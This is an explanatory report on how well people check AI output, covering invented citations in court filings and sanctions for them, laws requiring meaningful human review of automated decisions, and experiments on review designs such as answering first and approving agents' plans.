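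## Court records: unchecked AI work in law

Reporters needed internal documents to learn what Meta's ad review let through. Court filings are easier to study because anyone can read most of them. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and a judge who finds an invented case often names it in a written decision. Legal citations are also easy to check because each refers to a specific document that a reader can look up.

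However, much legal work never reaches a court. Contracts, wills and letters of advice may not be checked closely until a dispute arises years later.

### What it takes to check a citation

An American case citation gives the case's name, the volume and page where the decision begins, and often the page of a quoted passage. Any of these can be wrong, and even an accurate citation can refer to a case that doesn't support the argument.

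In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well AI finds such errors. They planted mistakes in excerpts from real briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI tools were widely available to lawyers. They then gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web and had it check the excerpts.

| Question | How to answer it | GPT-5's catch rate |
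|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look it up in a database | 100% |
| Is it the case named? | Compare the name with the volume and page | 97.1% |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | Search the text of the decision | 82.6% |
| Is the page number right? | Consult the official pages | 18.2% |
| Does it support the point? | Read the decision | 84.0% |
| Is it still good law? | See how later courts treated it | Not tested |

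GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current models may do better. The result for page numbers was poor because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. The AI also found more than ten mistakes that the briefs' human authors had made, including a citation to volume 216 instead of 276. But catch rates don't measure how many correct citations a tool wrongly flags.

Even looking up whether a case exists can wrongly flag real citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a search of CourtListener, a free database, for 27,949 citations from the old briefs. The search failed to find 2,854 (about 10%), mostly because they referred to the paid services Westlaw and Lexis. If five in every thousand citations were invented, the same search would flag those five along with about 100 real ones. Someone with access to a paid service would have to check which ones were real.

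Software can also flag a decision that a higher court has overturned. A lawyer still has to work out whether the overturned part matters, since the higher court may have reversed the decision on only one point.

A brief can pass all of these checks and still be bad for the client. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Hicks, who writes for the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, promotes its citation lookup but acknowledges that only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch a weak argument.

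### The database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about AI fabrications. It grew from 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) to 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The United States dominates the list, partly because its court records are easier to get. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

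Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a decision only if it finds or implies that someone relied on material invented by AI, but it also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was used. Many of the 2,334 entries involve only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the American entries in October. Of 1,492 entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026. Most entries don't name the AI tool. Among those that do, ChatGPT is the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and warned that tools from trusted legal companies still carry the risk. Firms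 that buy specialist products therefore still need to check the output.

#### Penalties

Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list a dollar amount above $1. The median of those amounts is $3,000, and the largest is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts include both fines and payments toward the other side's legal fees. Professional sanctions are recorded in 116 entries.

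Courts' responses range from mild to severe. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, a majority of a federal appeals court in Chicago only told a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for what the judge called "an astonishing number" of false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. Such payments give opponents another reason to check filings for AI errors. But a sanction that ends a case can hurt a client who had no part in the mistake.

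People who represent themselves face fines less often than lawyers do. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 such fines in the United States by early 2026, the largest over $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that many of these people had also abused the courts in other ways, so the false citations were often only one reason for the fine.

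How lawyers respond once an error is noticed can matter as much as the error. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette*, the judge called it a coverup when the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported.

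In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a similar correction in Delaware, where a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases. Such a correction makes a brief harder to check because it removes the clue that would have exposed the false statement.

### How common the problem is

Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. It stood at 117 for the fourth quarter by November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline to better AI models and tools.

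Part of the fall is probably due to delays in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but contained only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions belonged to earlier quarters. The latest figures will probably rise too.

Free models had not improved steadily either. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same legal drafting tasks and found that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier models. This matters most to people representing themselves, who are probably more likely to use free versions. They also seem to be filing more. A working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, as summarized by the legal technology newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, found that since generative AI arrived, federal courts have had more cases in which people represent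 themselves, and more filings in each of those cases. The database could therefore grow even if each filing became more reliable.

A much larger study, *A Typology of Typos* (Sobel, Liu and Park, 2026), examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no sign of a surge in bad citations. About 6% of the citations were defective in every year, including the years before lawyers had generative AI.

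This is compatible with thousands of court decisions about invented cases. If AI-drafted briefs made up 1% of all filings and a fifth of their citations were invented, on top of the usual human mistakes, the overall rate of defective citations would rise only from 6% to 6.2%, which would be easy to miss. The study also ends in 2025, before most of the cases in Charlotin's database.

Human and AI errors don't usually do the same damage. A reader can often find the right case despite a wrong digit in the citation, but not a case that doesn't exist. Sobel and colleagues argue that courts should treat citation errors alike whether a person or an AI made them. That seems right for punishment, since a case invented by a person would mislead the court just as badly. Equal treatment is less helpful for deciding what to check next, because one invented case is a good reason to distrust the whole brief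 and one wrong digit isn't.

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the database. Charlotin told the broadcaster NPR in 2025 that there were probably "many, many, many more" cases than the database contained, but told Robert in 2026 that there weren't that many, all things considered. Both could be true, because a large number of missed errors could still be a tiny share of all filings.

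The database also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. A judge can establish within minutes that a cited case doesn't exist. But if an AI overlooks the one precedent that would have won the client's case, the brief contains nothing false, and the client may never learn why they lost. Even if AI models stopped inventing cases and the database stopped growing, clients could still lose because of AI's weaker arguments.

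### Which check failed

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had an AI policy and a review process when it filed an emergency motion on April 9, 2026, about the insolvency of Prince Global Holdings, a British Virgin Islands company. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reports that AI had invented citations and sources and misquoted authorities. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* put the total at about 42 errors.

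Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, told the judge that the people preparing the motion hadn't followed the firm's AI policy. The firm's review before filing then missed the false citations. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught them, according to Carrier Management (2026). Above the Law (2026) reports that Dietderich learned of the errors on a Thursday, a week after the filing, and wrote to the judge that Saturday.

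The policy may even have weakened the later review, because a partner who assumes that colleagues have already verified the citations will sensibly spend the time on the argument. Above the Law points out that the firm advises OpenAI on the safe use of AI, so it can't have lacked expertise either.

According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the motion asked for *ex parte* relief. A judge can grant such relief before hearing from the other side, so the court may act before the opponent has checked the motion. Sullivan & Cromwell rechecked all its filings in the matter and found no other errors that it attributed to AI.

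Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over a 2025 brief containing authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on the local counsel, a lawyer who helps colleagues from elsewhere appear in that court. The local counsel received the brief at the last minute and lacked the time to catch its errors, but accepted responsibility for them.

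The local counsel reviewed the brief in name only, because nobody can check a brief properly in the minutes before a deadline. Sparing a lawyer who accepted the blame is humane, but it gives local lawyers less reason to refuse briefs that arrive too late to check.

Courts can also penalize a lawyer without penalizing the organization that sets the deadlines. Delaware's Court of Chancery fined a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger $2,500 for failing to verify a brief but didn't penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). The firm has more power than any one of its lawyers to make time for checking.

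#### Errors in judges' own orders

In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion contained quotations that weren't in the cited cases, and Wingate's order named people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, against the judge's policy, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both said their drafts had gone out before staff finished the usual review.

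The same two checks failed in Neals's chambers as at Sullivan & Cromwell, but a judge's signature has more immediate consequences. A false brief is only a request to a court, while Wingate's order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programs in public schools. Lawyers who spot an error in an order also have to tell the judge who will decide their case.

American Inns of Court's *AI and the Future of Junior Lawyers* argues that if AI can cause judges to make mistakes, no partner should send an AI-written motion straight to a client or a court. Few entries in the database involve errors by judges. Vaquill AI counts only about 20 American entries involving neither a lawyer nor a self-represented person, and those include experts and prosecutors as well as judges. The number may be low because judges are more careful, or because they have no opponent who can ask for a fine.

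### Associates who check instead of draft

Junior lawyers at Quinn Emanuel used to spend days writing a legal memo, until the firm had them vet AI drafts instead. Chris Kercher, then a litigator there, told Kahn that AI produces a draft in a fraction of the time.

A junior lawyer normally had to read a case to write a sentence about it, so drafting included a check on the citations. Now AI can supply both the sentence and the citation, and the junior lawyer has to decide whether to open the case at all. For a draft with 100 citations, confirming that each case exists takes less than two hours at a minute each, but reading enough of each to see whether it supports the point takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. If the firm expects the finished brief in a fraction of the old time, it may be leaving only enough time to confirm that the cases exist.

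John Quinn, Quinn Emanuel's founding partner, has set a near-term goal of AI work that is "80% or 90%" finished, according to *Quinn Emanuel founding partner talks AI*. If the unfinished part is a gap the AI has left for the lawyer to fill, most of the work is done. But if a tenth of the draft is wrong and looks like the rest, a lawyer has to check all of it.

LawFuel's *Quinn Emanuel’s “AI evangelist” quits to build the anti-pyramid law firm* (2026) reports that Kercher has since left and in August started a firm designed to work without the usual large base of junior lawyers. Experienced lawyers would then have to do the checking. They are probably better at it, but they have less time and cost more. The firm also depends on other firms to train its future senior lawyers. Even if AI does better legal research than most lawyers, as the Vals AI comparison suggested, somebody has to be able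 to recognize a bad argument.

No one knows how carefully lawyers in general check AI's work. Garner, who writes about legal language for the *ABA Journal*, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check citations and that firms have little reason to publicize a change in their habits. Surveys measure AI use instead. Hicks cites one from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates, the students who work at law firms between terms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. These figures don't show how many of them read the cases the AI cites.

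### Services with little lawyer involvement

Some legal services now give AI most of the work. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts through the courts. The regulator's conditions address several of the failures described above. The system can't propose case law, so it has no opportunity to invent a precedent. It takes a step only if the client approves, and named solicitors remain responsible for what it produces.

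The ban on case law is probably the most reliable of these conditions, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard against legal errors. A shop owner can confirm that a customer owes £2,000, but is unlikely to notice that a letter misstates the law on interest. But many businesses would otherwise write off a debt that size or pursue it without a lawyer, so Garfield can be useful without matching a careful solicitor.

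Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept a decision from an arbitrator instead of a judge. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI analyzes the documents and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and can change it before issuing it.

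That review has to be good because American courts can set aside an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds, which usually don't include ordinary mistakes about the facts or the law. The losing side can find an error in the decision, as Boies Schiller Flexner did in the motion, and still have to pay. Arbitration is also mostly private, so a researcher like Charlotin would have few decisions to count.

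## What the law requires of a human reviewer

If a law only requires a person to approve an AI's decision, a company can comply by having someone sign off without checking it. Several legislators and regulators have tried to describe what a real review involves, mostly by listing what the reviewer must have, such as training, information and the authority to disagree. None of the rules below sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

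| Rule | Who must comply | What the reviewer must be able to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems for hiring or credit | Understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | December 2027 for most |
| GDPR (EU data protection law), Article 22 | Organizations making significant decisions about people | Reconsider the decision and change it | May 2018 |
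| UK data protection law | The same, in the UK | Challenge the decision, with enough knowledge and independence | Already in force |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Organizations using AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public services | Weigh the primary evidence and override the output | January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| California privacy rules | Businesses above a revenue or data threshold | Interpret the output, analyze other information and change the decision | January 1, 2027 |

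### Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly a rule about design. The maker of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes staying alert to automation bias and being able to reverse an output. A separate article requires organizations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Except in some biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match, nobody has to approve each output, so it can be enough to have a person "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene.

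For most high-risk uses, the maker assesses its own compliance and keeps technical documents to prove it. Those documents can show that an override button exists, but not that an overseer would notice an error. The EU originally planned for these duties to apply from August 2026. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies and complains that nobody has explained how to comply.

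Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorizes. Even when consent or a contract permits the decision, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put an employee at the end of the process and argue that the article doesn't apply.

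The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder to make in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA said it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still covers the score when a bank employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. The ruling doesn't specify how much independent thought the employee would have to give the decision for Article 22 not to apply.

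In the UK, a decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. To make that involvement meaningful, *Human review*, an audit guide from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, recommends that organizations give reviewers a manageable caseload, training, and enough independence to influence senior managers. It also recommends logging each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons.

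The guide also treats reviewers as a possible source of errors. It recommends a way to reverse their decisions, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer". It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organization supplies deliberately misleading information to test whether a reviewer's input is meaningful. This resembles a planted-error experiment and could expose a reviewer who approves everything. But the ICO lists it only as an option to consider, so an organization can follow the main recommendations without measuring what its reviewers miss.

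### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies only if an AI output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. An employer could try to avoid the law by saying that a recruiter made the decision and the AI's score didn't matter.

On November 19, 2026, the state's attorney general adopted rules that make this harder. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text, under which a score, ranking or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The state still presumes the scores mattered, because the manager saw them.

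The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who made the decision independently analyzed substantial information other than the AI output and "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so. That person must also have expertise in the subject and the authority to conduct their own review. These requirements come close to a legal definition of genuine review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't meet them.

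Time may be the easiest of these to test. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* describes an employer whose AI picks 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. If a recruiter claimed to have reviewed all 87 independently in an hour, that would average 41 seconds each, and few people would believe it.

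An employer can also cite decisions that went against the AI, but these are weaker evidence than they seem. If 99% of an AI's recommendations are sound, someone who reviews 100 of them has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no bad ones, and so may have no good reason to disagree. An employer could also overrule the AI occasionally just to have disagreements on record. The ICO's mystery shopping would be more convincing, because the employer would know which recommendations the reviewer should have rejected.

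If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, the law covers its tool, though the failure isn't an offense. The employer must then tell rejected candidates about the AI's role within 30 days and, if they ask, offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The employer has 45 days to complete that review. The statute requires a trained reviewer who considers the available primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the output and "does not default to the system output". Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in this review.

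The right to a review protects people whom a decision turns down or gives worse terms. A patient in Colorado could probably ask for a review if an AI wrongly refused to renew their prescription. But if the AI wrongly approved a dangerous renewal, the patient would have no adverse decision to challenge, because they got what they asked for, even though this mistake may do far more harm.

People may also learn little about the check from the notices. One sample notice to a student in the August draft contains the words "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision." The student can't tell from this whether the reviewer spent an hour or a few seconds on the application.

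It is also uncertain when the law will take effect. According to Staney, a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and the adopted rules weren't yet final in early December. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses have 60 days to correct a violation. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) said businesses might have only two months to prepare once the requirements were settled, which it considered too little time to train reviewers and build the necessary records. Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Consumer groups including EPIC wanted stronger rules.

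California's rules are more lenient to employers. They apply only when AI substantially replaces human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A decision falls outside them if the reviewer knows how to interpret the AI's output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The hiring manager's review in Colorado's example would probably take the decision outside California's rules, with no presumption to overcome.

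### Physicians and lawyers

Some laws on health insurance specify the reviewer's profession. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, reports that Washington passed a law in 2026 requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health care benefit. Since January 2025, California has required that a physician or another qualified professional make any denial based on medical necessity, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Texas prohibited the use of algorithms to deny benefits in 2025, according to Khan.

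A medical license is good evidence of training, but a licensed reviewer may still lack time or information. Doctors signed Cigna's rapid denials. To find out whether a physician had really reviewed a denial, a regulator would need the insurer's records of which files the physician opened and for how long. Under California's wording, the regulator can at least look for evidence that the physician saw the patient's history, since the physician can't consider it otherwise.

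Khan found that some American bills remove a company's duty to disclose its use of AI if any human has reviewed the document. This encourages companies to review as little as possible, and a patient or customer who is not told about the AI has less reason to suspect a problem.

Lawyers had a duty to supervise others' work long before AI. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, require supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and assistants meet professional standards. In July 2024, the association advised in Formal Opinion 512 that how much a lawyer needs to check AI output depends on the tool and the task. In federal court, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law.

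These duties already apply to every kind of AI tool, but lawyers don't routinely have to prove that they have met them. A court usually asks what a lawyer checked only after someone has found a false citation, so a lawyer whose errors go unnoticed may never learn that their usual check was inadequate.

Programmers and advertisers have no comparable general duty. Colorado's law excludes advertising and marketing, and a change to a program isn't normally a decision about a particular person. A developer can usually merge an agent's code unread, and a shop can publish an AI-written ad unread, without breaking a law on human review. They may still be held responsible for the results. Consumer law prohibits misleading ads whoever wrote them, and products such as medical devices have their own safety rules. A company that uses a coding agent to build a hiring tool may need a human to oversee the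 tool's recommendations, even though no one has to read the tool's code.

### Can a mandate make review work?

Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that most require oversight that people can't provide. Green concluded that the policies also do harm, because a human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, which lets an agency keep using it without fixing it.

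The heart-sound trial supports the first part of this argument, because its participants would have met much of Colorado's test and still missed many of the failing AI's errors. But people checking emissions figures caught most of the garbled numbers, so Green's claim is too broad if it covers every kind of check. A fair rule would require evidence about the particular task.

Green similarly proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should have a say. This would prevent many empty reviews, but it can't replace an appeal, because an applicant would still need a way to point out that the agency has the wrong address. The agency would also need to update the evidence whenever it changed the AI model.

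Crootof and colleagues criticize careless legislation more than human review itself. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to supply a strength the algorithm lacks and expect to get the best of both. But the combination has problems of its own, such as automation bias. They propose that policymakers first decide what the person is for and then regulate the whole system, including its design and the organization around it, as governments do with railroads and nuclear reactors.

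They used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Article 14 still gives overseers the very broad aim of preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Colorado's review on request has a clearer purpose, since the reviewer reconsiders one person's rejection. But even if a legislature defined the job as catching rare errors, reviewers would still miss many of them. The definition would mainly help by making it possible to measure how many they miss.

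Unlike Green, who worries that human review excuses bad algorithms, Lobel (2024) worries in *Automation Rights* that it blocks good ones. Lobel argues that legislators list the risks of AI without comparing them with the errors people already make. Lobel wants the law to require automation where AI performs better, and sometimes to prohibit human intervention. Lobel supports Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of two California bills that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks, arguing that a human override could make the trucks less safe. Lobel also cites aviation, where planes may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if they use autopilot.

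The aviation example supports requiring automation, but not removing people, because the pilots stay in the cockpit and can take over. AI can be more accurate on average and still leave a rejected applicant with no one to hear their objection. Lobel's comparison also needs evidence that is often missing. Utah doesn't yet know whether its AI renews prescriptions more safely than clinicians do.

Lobel's criticism applies better to some laws than to others. The Texas prohibition could prevent an insurer from using a system that denies fewer valid claims than its doctors do. Colorado lets companies automate the original decision but bars the later reviewer from using AI, which may make the review worse. The rule has a sensible purpose, because a reviewer who consults the original AI may repeat its mistake. But a different system might find errors the reviewer would miss, as an automated check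 did in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Colorado could have barred only the use of the original system in the review.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Taking the blame protects the technology, and often the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A law on human review can put a reviewer in this position if it requires the reviewer's name on the decision but lets someone else set the workload.

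Colorado's law mostly avoids this by placing its duties on the business. The AI Act likewise makes companies responsible for the system's design and the overseers' training. Neither law stops a company from privately blaming the employee, but the evidence Colorado requires may help protect employees. If an employer has to document how much time a recruiter had for each candidate, the recruiter can use those records to prove that a careful review was impossible.

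Physicians who review insurance denials are more exposed to blame, because they put their professional names to decisions while the insurer controls their caseload. Khan describes a 2026 California bill, AB 2575, written to protect health care workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Complete protection, however, could also remove a reason to review carefully. An early version of another California bill, SB 1011, dealt more directly with the pressure on reviewers by proposing to prohibit performance measures that might push workers who run critical infrastructure to accept an AI's recommendation.

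A lawyer who signs a brief can refuse to sign it, so they have much more control than a junior lawyer who gets two hours to check 100 citations. Federal Rule 11 partly accounts for this by requiring courts, except in unusual circumstances, to hold a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations of the rule. That gives the firm a reason to allow enough time for checking. State courts have their own rules and may penalize only the lawyer, as one in Delaware did.

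Meta's terms on AI edits come closest to Elish's description, although the party that takes the blame is usually a business. No general law on human review gives the advertiser a right to approve an edited ad before it runs.

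## Tests of designs meant to keep human judgement effective

The laws on human review mostly describe what a reviewer needs and leave employers to decide how to provide it. Researchers have tested several ways to arrange the work so that reviewers notice more errors. Some helped, though often less than their designers hoped, and a design that works for one task can fail at another.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

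People usually follow AI advice according to their general impression of how good the AI is, and seldom examine each piece on its merits. An explanation beside the advice may therefore only make the AI seem more competent. Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt this habit, most often by making people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Much of the later work cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others were given one of three "forcing" designs: they had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

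| Share who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. But it made almost no difference over all the questions, so it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, though that gap could be due to chance. If both differences held in a job where the AI was wrong only 2% of the time, forcing would be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did at least about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

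People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's share rose from 3% to 6%, a rise that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient the AI had missed. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so an employer who chose a design by surveying staff might reject an effective one.

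Later results conflict. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some studies found that forcing made automation bias worse. Answering first showed no benefit in the heart-sound trial. Kahn reported a trial in which doctors did better when ChatGPT gave its diagnosis before they gave theirs.

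One likely reason is that the errors were of different kinds. The simulated AI in the meal experiment failed to recognize a food that was plainly in the picture. Someone who had already looked for the pasta would notice that the AI had left it out. A person predicting whether a patient will become violent usually has no such clue, so their first answer gives them little reason to reject the AI's.

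The effect of giving a first answer probably also depends on confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. More confident people were less likely to switch, even after the analysis accounted for who was right. Giving a first answer may therefore protect confident people from being swayed by the AI, but this helps only if their confidence is justified. In the heart-sound trial, participants became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were as good as before.

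What a design makes people think about also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both kinds of question worked no better and may have worked worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design by its popularity.

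A milder form of forcing gives people only part of an explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced overreliance in two studies, in which people found the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. But *AI Watchdog* describes research in which a partial solution did better than no explanation and worse than the complete solution. People may have benefited more from being able to check a solution than from having to work out the missing part.

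Answering first suits medical images and other cases in which an expert can form an opinion within a minute or two. It is impractical for a 30-page brief, because a lawyer who wrote one before reading the AI's would save no time. The lawyer could instead list the arguments and precedents they expect before reading the draft. None of the studies above tested this, but it might help with omissions, which a reader can't find by checking the draft's citations.

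### Fewer and larger decisions

A person can judge an agent's plan once and then only the steps that could do serious damage, instead of approving every action. This should reduce approval fatigue, and people may have an opinion on what they are asked to judge. Dhanorkar and colleagues use the term "co-planning" for preparing the work jointly with the agent. The developers they interviewed drafted plans with the agent and sometimes gave it part of the solution to start from.

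The most direct test is *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Computer-use agents operate websites and programs through the screen, as a person would. In the study, 48 people supervised these agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

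Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did much less to improve people's chances of stopping a problematic action once it was visible on the screen. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

Reducing the number of harmful actions is still valuable. Suppose an agent takes 20 harmful actions in 100 tasks and its user stops a quarter of them, so 15 do damage. If agreeing on a plan halves the number of harmful actions, only 7 or 8 do damage, even though the user still stops only a quarter.

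Interviews suggested that participants let some actions through because they did not recognize that the moment called for a decision, even though they had a stop button. Such moments are hard to pick out when an agent pauses before every click, and an agent that never pauses may continue past them before the user notices.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how much oversight each kind of action needs. Its examples of actions that need an explicit rule include transferring money, deleting data, handling passwords, changing permissions and sending messages to outsiders. This is a recommendation rather than a test, but developers can follow it without guessing which of several hundred requests will matter.

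#### When people approve plans without reading them

People can approve a plan without really reviewing it, just as they can an action. *Waypoint* (2026) describes HULA, a system in which engineers must approve an agent's coding plan before the agent changes any files. In real use, engineers approved 82% of the plans. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, but neither figure measures how carefully people read them. *Waypoint* also cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust.

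A reader can see from a list of steps what the agent plans to do, but not which steps rest on guesses. "Update the billing module" looks equally reasonable whether or not the agent has checked what else depends on that module. The questions about assumptions that Ghosh and colleagues tested may help expose such guesses, although the test was on writing, not code. *Waypoint* proposes keeping the plan after the work is finished, alongside evidence of what the agent did, so that the developer can compare the two. This would help the developers who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they treat the plan as an account of what happened.

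Requiring people to approve an AI's work doesn't ensure that they check it. For *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool for reviewing scientific literature that required a researcher to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 35% of 63 participants rated their trust in AI summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected to save more time tended to trust the summaries more, though the link was weak. The survey measured attitudes after a short trial, so it can't show how many people would skip the checks in a review under their own name.

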